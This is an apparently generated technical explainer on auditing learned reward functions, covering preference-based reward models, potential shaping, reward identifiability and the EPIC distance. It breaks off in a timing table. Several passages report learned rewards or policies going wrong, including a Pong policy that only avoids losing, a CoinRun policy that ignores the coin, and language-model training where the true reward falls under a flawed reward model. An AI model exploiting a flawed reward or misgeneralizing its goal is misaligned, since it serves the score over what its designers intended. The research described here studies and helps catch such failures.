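# Auditing and comparing learned reward functions

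## What is a learned reward function, and why inspect it directly?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Designers can usually write down a reward for a game, but for most other tasks nobody knows how to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. A common remedy is to fit the reward to human data instead, which produces a learned reward function. Training then pushes the program towards whatever this function scores highly, so an error in the function becomes an error in behaviour. Auditing a learned reward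 function means finding out what it rewards, preferably before any program has trained on it.

### States, policies and regret

In a drive to the airport, the *state* $s$ is the situation at one moment, including which junction the car has reached and how heavy the traffic is. An *action* $a$ is a choice open to the driver, such as a left turn. A *transition* is the step from $s$ by way of $a$ to the next state $s'$. Chance can affect the next state, because a turn that usually leads to a clear road may lead into a queue. A *reward function* $R(s,a,s')$ gives a number to every transition. For example, it could give 10 to the transition that ends at the airport and 0 to all others.

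The whole drive is a *trajectory* $\tau$. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$g(\tau;R)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a route that arrives on the third transition has a return of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, while one that arrives on the fifth has a return of 6.56. Discounting therefore favors routes that arrive sooner.

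A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. *Regret* is the return lost, as measured by one reward, by following a policy chosen using another reward. If a learned reward contains a stray bonus for main roads, and its optimal policy takes the five-step route, the regret under the original reward is 8.1 minus 6.56, or 1.54.

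A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states, a discount factor and a reward. In reward learning, the reward is unknown. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) assume that the designer knows the possible states, the actions and the discount factor, but can learn about the starting states and transition probabilities only by acting in the environment.

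### Learning a reward from people

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy from a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell took up in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), uses demonstrations of behaviour to infer a reward that would explain them. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert supplies routes through a city, and the learner adjusts the parameters of a reward until it explains those routes as well as possible. A reward of zero everywhere explains any set of routes, because every policy is optimal under it, and according to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations however many one collects. Methods therefore add an assumption. Maximum-entropy methods assume that the expert's chance of taking a route rises exponentially with its total reward, which allows for the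 mistakes real demonstrators make. Gleave and Toyer describe the most popular version of the time in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Some tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network $\hat r$ so that its reward, summed over each clip $\sigma$, predicted the choice:

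$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here $o$ stands for what the policy observes. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is related to the Elo ratings in chess. If one clip's summed reward is higher by 1, the person has a 73% chance of preferring that clip. The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, so comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robotics tasks. With 900, gathered in under an hour, it trained a robot to do backflips. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same method as standard for language models, where people compare two answers to a prompt instead of two clips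 and the fitted network is called a *reward model*.

People can also score one attempt at a time. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected ratings of single trajectories and fitted the reward by classification, training it to predict the rating class. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that classification ignores the order of the classes, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. They add regression, which turns each rating into a target number and trains the network to reduce the squared difference between that target and its predicted reward for the whole segment. The combination did better than classification alone on six simulated control tasks, but the ratings were synthetic and lacked the inconsistency of human ones. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons because people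 struggle to give consistent scores. They also found that regression worked much worse than comparisons on continuous-control tasks, even when an oracle supplied exact reward totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

Auditing research also uses regression. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted networks directly to the true rewards of simple games. Human error can't affect such a fit, so any fault in the learned reward must have another cause.

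### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

The obvious way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch the trajectories that the policy produces. Gleave and colleagues call this the *rollout method*. Researchers have judged rewards this way since the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, and it can reveal that a reward is missing something. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward for the video game Pong only to comparisons gathered at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endlessly repeating volleys.

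However, training a policy often takes a lot of compute, and the resulting verdict on the reward can be wrong in either direction. In a *false alarm*, the reward is right but policy training fails, so the rollouts look bad and the auditor blames the reward. Gleave and colleagues call this a false negative.

Razin and colleagues show how this can happen with language models. They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order, and they prove that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee training at a useful speed. Speed also depends on reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ across answers the policy is likely to give. If those scores are nearly equal, the training signal almost vanishes. The time needed for a given gain is at least on the order of the variance to the power −1/3, so it grows without limit as the variance shrinks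 toward zero.

To test this, they took a perfectly accurate reward, squeezed its scores closer together without changing their order, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on it. The true reward rose more slowly than it did under less accurate reward models, which correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. Even the unaltered ground-truth reward did worse than a learned reward model over the first couple of passes through the data. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could even fall, so an auditor who stopped early would have chosen a flawed reward over the correct one.

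A policy can also produce bad rollouts when the reward is correct and training appears to have succeeded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in the platform game CoinRun on the intended reward, 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the policy generally ran past it to the end, because the training levels hadn't distinguished reaching the coin from going right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

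*False comfort* is the more dangerous error because nobody has a reason to look further. It occurs when the policy behaves well only in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues illustrate it with three states, A, B and C. In their example, the user values these states at 10, 5 and 0, but the learned reward assigns them 10, 0 and 5. In the test environment, the policy goes to A and regret is zero. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the state the user likes least, and regret is 5. Reading the three learned values would expose the fault, but more rollouts of the trained policy in the test environment would not, because an optimal policy that can reach A never has to choose between B and C.

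### Spurious features

A learned reward can be right on all its training data and still depend on a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the intended reward in that data but should not affect the learned reward. The usual example is a car with a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine introduced it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) for a policy that copies a driver. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking from the light and ignore the road. Michaud and colleagues adapted the example to rewards. A reward learned from the same driver may fit the demonstrations by giving a positive score to braking when the indicator is lit. But the driver brakes because of a pedestrian, and the braking turns on the light, so this reward would score a stop on an empty motorway as highly as a stop at a crossing.

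Testing on held-out demonstrations does not catch this, because the light and the braking occur together there too. de Haan and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment by Wang and colleagues in which some policies also received the car's past positions. These policies predicted held-out driving better than the others, but when they drove the simulated car, they covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. That experiment tested policies that imitate driving, but *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of learned rewards. In three robot tasks, rewards learned from preferences depended on the wrong causes even with many comparisons.

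### Are objectives simpler than policies?

Inspecting a learned reward function directly helps only if a person can understand it. Michaud and colleagues think a reward may be easier to understand than a policy, and they borrow an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. A visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn but knows the destination, which is much simpler to describe than the route. Ng and Russell had earlier called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Michaud and colleagues also suggest that policies could become much more complicated as systems become more capable, while human objectives, though too complicated to write down, should stay about as complicated as they are now. If so, the advantage of inspecting the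 reward rather than the policy will grow over time.

The forecast depends on human objectives staying roughly constant in complexity, which Michaud and colleagues expect but do not measure. The argument also requires the learned reward to be about as simple as the objective behind it, which is not guaranteed. A network may encode a simple goal in a complicated form, for instance through potential shaping, an added term that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A reward model can also be larger than the policy. Razin and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters to train policies with about 3 billion or fewer. Finally, inspecting the reward cannot reveal a fault that arises in policy training, as in CoinRun. Michaud and colleagues accept this last point and see a continuing need to interpret policies as well.

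### Audits with and without a ground truth

An auditor's options depend on whether the *ground-truth reward*, the one the designer intends, is available. It usually is in a benchmark, where the researcher withholds a known reward, such as a game's score, learns a reward from data, and then compares the two. The comparison can use a distance such as EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues devised for comparing rewards without training a policy. Where no known reward exists, they suggest that benchmark makers train a reward on a large body of human data and use it as a substitute. Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as their ground truth because human evaluation is expensive. Closeness to a substitute shows agreement with people only to the extent that the substitute represents their preferences accurately.

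In real use there is normally no ground-truth reward. As Michaud and colleagues point out, people learn rewards because they cannot specify the true one by hand. A distance can then only compare learned rewards with one another. Gleave and colleagues propose training several rewards with different techniques or data and clustering them. They consider a larger cluster more likely to be correct, since several methods arrived at a similar result.

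The value of this agreement depends on whether the methods make different mistakes. Footage from a car with a brake indicator could cause the same error in all of them, and in the study of three robot tasks every method of collecting preferences was prone to causal confusion. Clustering is safer as a way to save labour. An auditor still has to inspect one reward directly to find out which inputs its output depends on, but can then use the findings as a first guess about neighbouring rewards.

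## When do two different reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

Anyone who clusters learned rewards, or compares one with a ground truth, needs a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the $L_2$ distance can be large between rewards that rank policies identically and small between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two rewards over all transitions. Suppose some policies do better than others under a reward $R$. Multiplying $R$ by 100 makes every return 100 times larger, so the ranking of policies stays the same, but $R$ and $100R$ are far apart. The rewards $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ hardly differ on any transition, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

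A useful comparison of reward functions has to ignore changes that don't affect the ranking of policies. In a fixed environment, the three such changes are positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

### Scaling and potential shaping

*Positive scaling* multiplies the reward by a constant $c>0$. This also multiplies every expected return by $c$, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

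*Potential shaping* comes from the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and set

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The potential works like height on a hill: the added term pays for climbing and charges for coming back down. To see why it is harmless, add up the extra reward over the first $T$ steps of a trajectory:

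$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials in the sum cancel, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\gamma < 1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term tends to zero as $T \to \infty$, so shaping changes the infinite-horizon discounted return by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

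Gleave and colleagues note that adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case, with $\Phi$ equal to $c/(\gamma-1)$ everywhere. This holds only if the task never ends. In the drive to the airport, an extra 2 for every transition until arrival would raise the return of the three-step route from 8.1 to 13.52 and that of the five-step route from 6.56 to 14.75. The slower route would then have the higher return because it receives the bonus on more transitions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) rules this out by requiring the potential to be zero in any state that ends the task.

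### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, and from either one the agent can move to the other or stay put. The discount factor is 0.5. The reward $R$ pays 1 for arriving in state 1, including by staying there, and 0 otherwise. Now shape it with $\Phi(0)=0$ and $\Phi(1)=2$:

| Transition | $R$ | $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
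| 0→1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| 1→0 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

The two rewards agree on only one transition out of four. Anyone who read the last column without knowing its history might conclude that the designer wanted the agent to enter state 1 and did not care whether it stayed. The returns tell a different story. For an agent that starts in state 1 they are:

| Behaviour | Return under $R$ | Return under the shaped reward |
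|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 for ever | 2 | 0 |
| Leave, come straight back, then stay | 1 | −1 |
| Shuttle between the states for ever | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| Leave and stay in state 0 | 0 | −2 |

Every return from state 1 is lower by $\Phi(1) = 2$, so the order is the same. Staying in state 1 gives zero reward under the shaped reward function but is still optimal there. Returns from state 0 don't change, because $\Phi(0)=0$. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is zero because it is unaffected by scale and shaping.

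The −2 penalty for leaving state 1 is essential. If it were 0 and the bonus for entering remained, an agent in state 1 would earn 1.33 by repeatedly leaving and re-entering it forever, and 0 by staying. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to added rewards of this kind, which no potential can produce.

### Moving reward between outcomes

Some actions have uncertain results. *S'-redistribution*, which Skalse and colleagues introduced, changes the reward of individual outcomes but keeps the average for each state and action:

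$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big]$$

Suppose a left turn leads to a clear road 80% of the time and into a queue otherwise. A reward of 5 for the clear road and 0 for the queue averages 4, as does a reward of 2 for the clear road and 12 for the queue. The second reward favours the queue, but the driver can't choose the outcome, so replacing one reward with the other changes neither the turn's expected reward nor the ranking of policies. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward of an impossible transition, since an outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the average.

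If a reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute between outcomes, so this ambiguity doesn't arise in the many theoretical treatments that define rewards that way. It does arise when a learned reward takes the next state as an input.

### What happens when the environment changes

The telescoping sum does not use the transition probabilities, so rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping have the same optimal policies under any dynamics and any starting states, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that if an added term is not potential shaping, then for some reward and some dynamics it makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal.

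The converse applies only to terms that must be safe for every reward, so a particular pair of rewards can be an exception. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an example in a world with only two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. One reward function gives 1 if action $a_1$ in $s_1$ leads back to $s_1$, and 0.5 if it leads to $s_2$. The other swaps those two values, and both give 0 for everything else. No combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other, but both rank policies by how often they take $a_1$ in $s_1$, with later occasions discounted, whatever the transition probabilities are.

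The condition on the discount factor is easy to overlook. If we shape the two-state reward with $\Phi(1)=4$ instead of 2, still using $\gamma=0.5$, the four values become 0, 3, −4 and −1. With $\gamma=0.5$ the best policy is still to go to state 1 and stay. But if we then train a policy on this reward with $\gamma=0.9$, staying in state 1 gives −1 at every step, for a discounted total of −10, while leaving gives −4 once. The optimal policy is now to go to state 0 and stay there. Under the original $R$, state 1 is best with either discount factor. Skalse and Abate note that practitioners usually pick the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to determine afterwards which value a given policy is based on.

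S'-redistribution is safe only while the dynamics stay fixed. If traffic worsens and the left turn leads into a queue half the time, the reward of 5 and 0 averages 2.5 and the reward of 2 and 12 averages 7. A third reward, of 10 and −20, also averaged 4 before the change and now averages −5. Any new average is possible, because the two numbers can be chosen to give both the old average and the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that redistribution under the old dynamics can give any chosen expected reward under the new dynamics to every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. Two rewards that were interchangeable in a simulator can therefore lead to opposite behaviour on the road.

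### Why there are only three

Skalse and Abate proved that, in a fixed environment, two rewards give the same ordering of policies exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues later based the STARC family of reward distances on this theorem.

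The proof splits a policy's expected return $J(\pi)$ into a part that depends on the policy and a part that depends on the reward. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions discounted. Let $r(s,a)$ be the average reward for doing so. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

Redistribution does not change $r$, so it does not change $J$. Scaling multiplies $J$ by $c$, and shaping subtracts the average potential of the starting states from $J$. None of these transformations can change which of two policies has the higher $J$.

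Conversely, suppose two rewards order all policies alike. Their expected returns, $J_1$ and $J_2$, are both linear in the visit counts $d_\pi$, and the visit counts of different policies fill a solid region. Two linear functions with the same order throughout such a region must have the same contour lines, so $J_1=aJ_2+b$ with $a>0$. Scaling the second reward by $a$ and shaping it with a potential of $-b$ on the starting states removes the difference. Skalse and Abate handle the remaining case, where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are identical, by counting dimensions. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, $r$ has $|S||A|$ entries, while the visit counts span only $|S|(|A|-1)+1$ dimensions. That leaves $|S|-1$ directions in which $r$ can change without affecting any policy's return. Potentials that average zero over the starting states already supply $|S|-1$ directions, so there is no fourth kind of harmless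 change.

The two-state example has four average rewards, and the visit counts span three dimensions. If the agent starts in state 0, the one remaining direction corresponds to changing the value of $\Phi(1)$.

The distribution of starting states can affect how a reward orders policies. But if two rewards order policies the same way for one starting distribution, they do so for every starting distribution, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

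### The same best policy, a different ranking

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. In the two-state example, if we lower $R$'s reward for leaving state 1 from 0 to −3, going to state 1 and staying there is still optimal from either state. But for an agent that starts in state 1, the change reverses the order of shuttling and settling in state 0. Under $R$, shuttling has a return of 0.67 and settling in state 0 has a return of 0, whereas under the altered reward their returns are −3.33 and −3.

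Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes that keep the optimal policies. Choose a new value $\psi(s)$ for every state, as freely as you like, and then set the rewards so that

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\psi(S')\big]\le\psi(s)$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under $R_1$. Optimal actions attain the chosen value and all others fall short of it, but they can fall short by any amount. This class is much larger than the one that keeps the whole ordering.

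For a perfect optimiser in an unchanging environment, it would be enough for two reward functions to agree on which policies are optimal. Real training often stops at a policy that is only better than similar policies, so the ranking of suboptimal policies determines what the system does. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ordering of all policies.

### What behaviour can reveal about a reward

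Because many rewards fit the same demonstrations, the true reward is only *partially identifiable* from them, meaning a learner can narrow it down to a class of functions but not to a single one. Skalse and colleagues worked out this class for several kinds of data, assuming the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

| What the learner observes | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
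| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the optimal policies |
| A noisy expert's policy | Shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one potential for all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible transitions |

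"Noisy" means that worse mistakes are rarer in a known way, as in the Bradley-Terry model. For the expert's policy, this includes both the maximum-entropy model and *Boltzmann rationality*, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its long-run value.

A fallible expert can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one, as the two-state example shows. A perfect expert always goes to state 1 and stays, which fits $R$, the shaped reward and the altered reward with −3 equally well. Now consider a Boltzmann-rational expert with a noise parameter of 1. Under $R$, leaving state 1 lowers the long-run return by 1, and the expert leaves 27% of the time. Under the altered reward, leaving lowers the return by 4 and the rate drops to 2%, so enough demonstrations would separate these two rewards. Under the shaped reward, leaving lowers the return by 1 and the rate is 27% again, so no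 number of demonstrations could separate it from $R$.

Error-free comparisons show which of two trajectories is better but not by how much. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10. An even gamble between the worst and the best is then better than a guaranteed middle outcome, but if the values are 0, 9 and 10, it is worse. A judge who never errs ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, so a policy trained on a reward function learned from those comparisons may take the wrong gambles. If the judge errs more often when the values are closer together, the error rate shows how large the gap is.

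For the noisy expert, this is mostly reassuring. Shaping and redistribution don't change the ranking of policies, so any reward function in the class gives the right ranking in the environment where it was learned. A wrong guess at the noise parameter doesn't change the ranking either, because it only rescales the reward. Skalse and Abate show that this is the only error in the Boltzmann model that is sure to preserve the ranking. People are not exactly Boltzmann-rational, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

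Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may also stop doing so when the environment changes. The driver's behaviour in ordinary traffic fits a reward of 5 for the clear road and 0 for the queue as well as it fits 10 and −20, so which pair is learned depends on the details of the learning algorithm. Data from a second environment can help distinguish them, though more data from ordinary traffic won't. If the learner also found that the turn is worth 2.5 on average when a queue and a clear road are equally likely, only 5 and 0 would fit both facts. Skalse and colleagues recommend combining data from different environments because most data sources leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined within a single environment.

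## How does EPIC measure the distance between two reward functions?

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) first rewrites each reward function in a standard form that potential shaping cannot alter. It then measures how strongly the two standard forms correlate over a sample of transitions, which makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant. The resulting distance is between 0 and 1, and it is 0 for any two rewards that differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues believed EPIC was the first method to compare reward functions numerically without training a policy.

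EPIC does not remove the third harmless change, S'-redistribution, because Gleave and colleagues count two rewards as equivalent only if they have the same optimal policies under all transition probabilities. EPIC therefore treats the two rewards for the left turn (5 and 0, or 2 and 12) as different.

### The canonical form

The standard form of a reward $R$ is its *canonically shaped reward*:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

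The lower-case letters denote the transition in question, and the capitals denote random draws. $A$ comes from a chosen distribution over actions, and $S$ and $S'$ come independently from a chosen distribution over states.

The formula is easier to read with a shorthand. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in $s$ and landing in a random state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all states. Then

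$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\bar m$$

So the canonical form is the original reward with more shaping on top, using $m$ as the potential, minus a constant.

To see why this undoes earlier shaping, suppose somebody has already shaped $R$ with a potential $\Phi$. Each added term cancels one part of what they did:

- $-m(s)$ cancels the potential of the current state. Raising $\Phi(s)$ by 1 lowers the reward of every transition out of $s$ by 1. It also lowers the average $m(s)$ by 1, and subtracting the average restores the loss.
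- $\gamma m(s')$ cancels the potential of the next state. Raising $\Phi(s')$ by 1 raises the reward for arriving in $s'$ by $\gamma$, but it lowers $m(s')$ by 1 and therefore $\gamma m(s')$ by $\gamma$.
- $-\gamma\bar m$ cancels a constant. The first two terms leave behind a multiple of the average potential, which is the same for every transition, and this term removes it. It also removes any constant that somebody has added to the whole reward.

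The cancellation is exact if $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution. In the canonical form, the average reward from every state is zero, and when $\gamma<1$ no other shaped version of the reward has this property.

Shaping can't change the canonical reward whichever distributions are chosen, but broad distributions make it less sensitive to an error in the reward of a single transition. Gleave and colleagues derive the size of this effect. With 100 equally likely states, five equally likely actions and a discount factor of 0.99, raising the reward of one transition by 1 changes the terms added by canonicalization by at most about 0.002. If the distribution concentrates on a few states, one odd value can shift the canonical reward of many other transitions.

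The formula draws $S'$ independently of the state and action, so it also evaluates the reward on transitions that may never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may be inaccurate on such transitions.

### The two-state example in canonical form

In the two-state example, $R$ is 1 for arriving in state 1, the discount factor is 0.5, and the shaped version uses a potential of 2 on state 1. The table also includes a third reward, which is 1 for changing state and 0 for staying put. All distributions are uniform.

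| Transition | $R$ | Shaped $R$ | Change reward | $C(R)$ | $C$(shaped $R$) | $C$(change reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1→0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For the shaped reward, the average from state 0 is 1, the average from state 1 is −1, and the overall average is 0. The canonical value of 0→1 is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. Calculating the other three transitions the same way gives a column identical to the one for $R$.

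Canonicalising $R$ itself only subtracts 0.5 from every value. Canonicalising any reward that depends only on the next state also just subtracts a constant, because $m$ is then the same for every state.

### Pearson distance

The second step compares the canonical rewards over a *coverage distribution*, the distribution of transitions on which the comparison takes place. If $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards over those transitions, the distance is

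$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the correlation, so $R$ and $100R$ have a distance of 0.

The square root ensures that the Pearson distance obeys the triangle inequality. When both sets of values are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the Pearson distance is half the root-mean-square difference between them, so it is an ordinary distance between the rescaled rewards. Two different rewards can still be at distance 0, which makes EPIC a *pseudometric* rather than a metric.

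Before canonicalisation, $R$ and its shaped version have a correlation of 0.71 and a Pearson distance of about 0.38. After canonicalisation, the distance is 0. The canonicalised change reward is uncorrelated with both, so its distance from each is about 0.71. The reward $-R$, which incentivises staying out of state 1, is at distance 1 from $R$.

The altered reward from the last section, which gives −3 for leaving state 1, has an EPIC distance of about 0.35 from $R$, even though the two have the same optimal policies.

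Small distances correspond to very high correlations. A distance of 0.1 means a correlation of 0.98, 0.2 means 0.92, and 0.5 means only 0.5. Two rewards at a distance of 0.5 are therefore much closer to being unrelated than the midpoint of the scale suggests.

The triangle inequality helps when a benchmark uses a substitute for the ground-truth reward. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward, any learned reward within 0.10 of the substitute is within 0.15 of the true reward.

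### Estimating the distance from samples

With a few states, a program can compute every average exactly. For larger tasks, Gleave and colleagues estimate the distance in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of $N_V$ transitions from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of $N_M$ states and actions for the averages inside the canonical form.
3. For each transition in the first batch, estimate $m(s)$ and $m(s')$ by averaging over the second batch, and compute the canonical value of both rewards.
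4. Compute the Pearson distance between the two lists of canonical values.

The constant $\gamma\bar m$ can be left out because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. The number of reward queries grows with $N_V$ times $N_M$. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 of each, or about a billion queries. That is feasible for a small network but would take a great deal of compute for a reward model with billions of parameters.

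### Two simpler distances, and why they fail

No established distance existed for comparison, so Gleave and colleagues built two baselines.

*Episode return correlation*, or ERC, takes a set of complete trajectories, computes the return of each under both rewards, and then computes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. The idea is natural because policies are trained to maximise returns, and researchers had already made scatter plots of one reward's returns against another's.

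ERC fails when trajectories can start in different states, because shaping then lowers their returns by different amounts. This adds variation unrelated to the policy's actions.

Suppose the two-state example has four equally likely trajectories. From each starting state, the agent either goes to state 0 and stays there or goes to state 1 and stays there. $R$ and $-R$ rank these trajectories in opposite order, and their ERC distance is 1. If both are shaped with a potential of 20 on state 1, every trajectory that starts in state 1 loses 20 under both rewards. This shared loss outweighs the other differences in return, and the ERC distance falls to 0.10. Shaping can also make equivalent rewards look different. If one copy of $R$ is shaped with a potential of 20 and another with −20, their ERC distance is 0.995. The EPIC distance is 1 between $R$ and $-R$ and 0 between the two copies of $R$,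 whatever the potentials.

The other baseline, *nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC), searches all scaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other reward, and measures the remaining gap. It holds the second reward fixed because a search that could rescale both would shrink them towards zero and always find a distance of 0. To make the gap relative, NPEC divides it by the second reward's own distance from zero, again after the best possible shaping.

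This makes the distance depend on the order of the two rewards. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two states, no discounting and a coverage distribution that contains only self-transitions, so shaping has no effect. Reward A is 0 in one state and 2 in the other, while reward B is 1 in both. Rescaling A to 0 and 1 makes it match B in one state and differ by 1 in the other. The average gap is then 0.5, which is the distance from A to B. No rescaling of B brings its average gap from A below 1, so the distance from B to A is 1.

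In practice, NPEC can also overestimate or underestimate the distance. Outside small tasks, it searches over potentials by fitting a neural network with gradient descent, which may stop short of the best answer, and the reported distance is the ratio of two such answers.

### Tests on hand-written rewards

Gleave and colleagues first compared rewards whose relationship they knew. In one test, on a three-by-three grid, a reward named Dense was a rescaled and shaped version of one named Sparse. The two looked quite different, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.

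The EPIC distance between two more rewards, Path and Cliff, is 0.27. If every move succeeds, they have the same optimal policy, which follows the middle row. Under Cliff, a slip off that row receives a penalty of 4. When slips are likely enough, the best policy for Cliff follows the top row, away from the edge, despite a penalty of 1. Someone who compared the two rewards only by rollouts in the grid without slips could conclude that they were equivalent.

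*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) treats the same property as a fault. In its experiments, the rewards learned by one method had a clearly different EPIC score from the rest, although the resulting policies performed about equally well. This criticism is reasonable if the environment will never change. But for an auditor who doesn't know where a reward will be used, a distance that separates Path from Cliff is more informative than one that doesn't.

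In the second test, PointMass, which has continuous states, an agent on a line accelerates left or right to try to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin, the dense reward adds shaping based on the distance from it, and each comes with or without a penalty for hard acceleration. The coverage distribution came from a random policy. The EPIC distance between equivalent sparse and dense rewards was less than 0.001. For one such pair, NPEC gave 0.58 because its search didn't reach the optimum, and ERC gave 0.56 because the starting position varies.

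Gleave and colleagues also timed 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards:

| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
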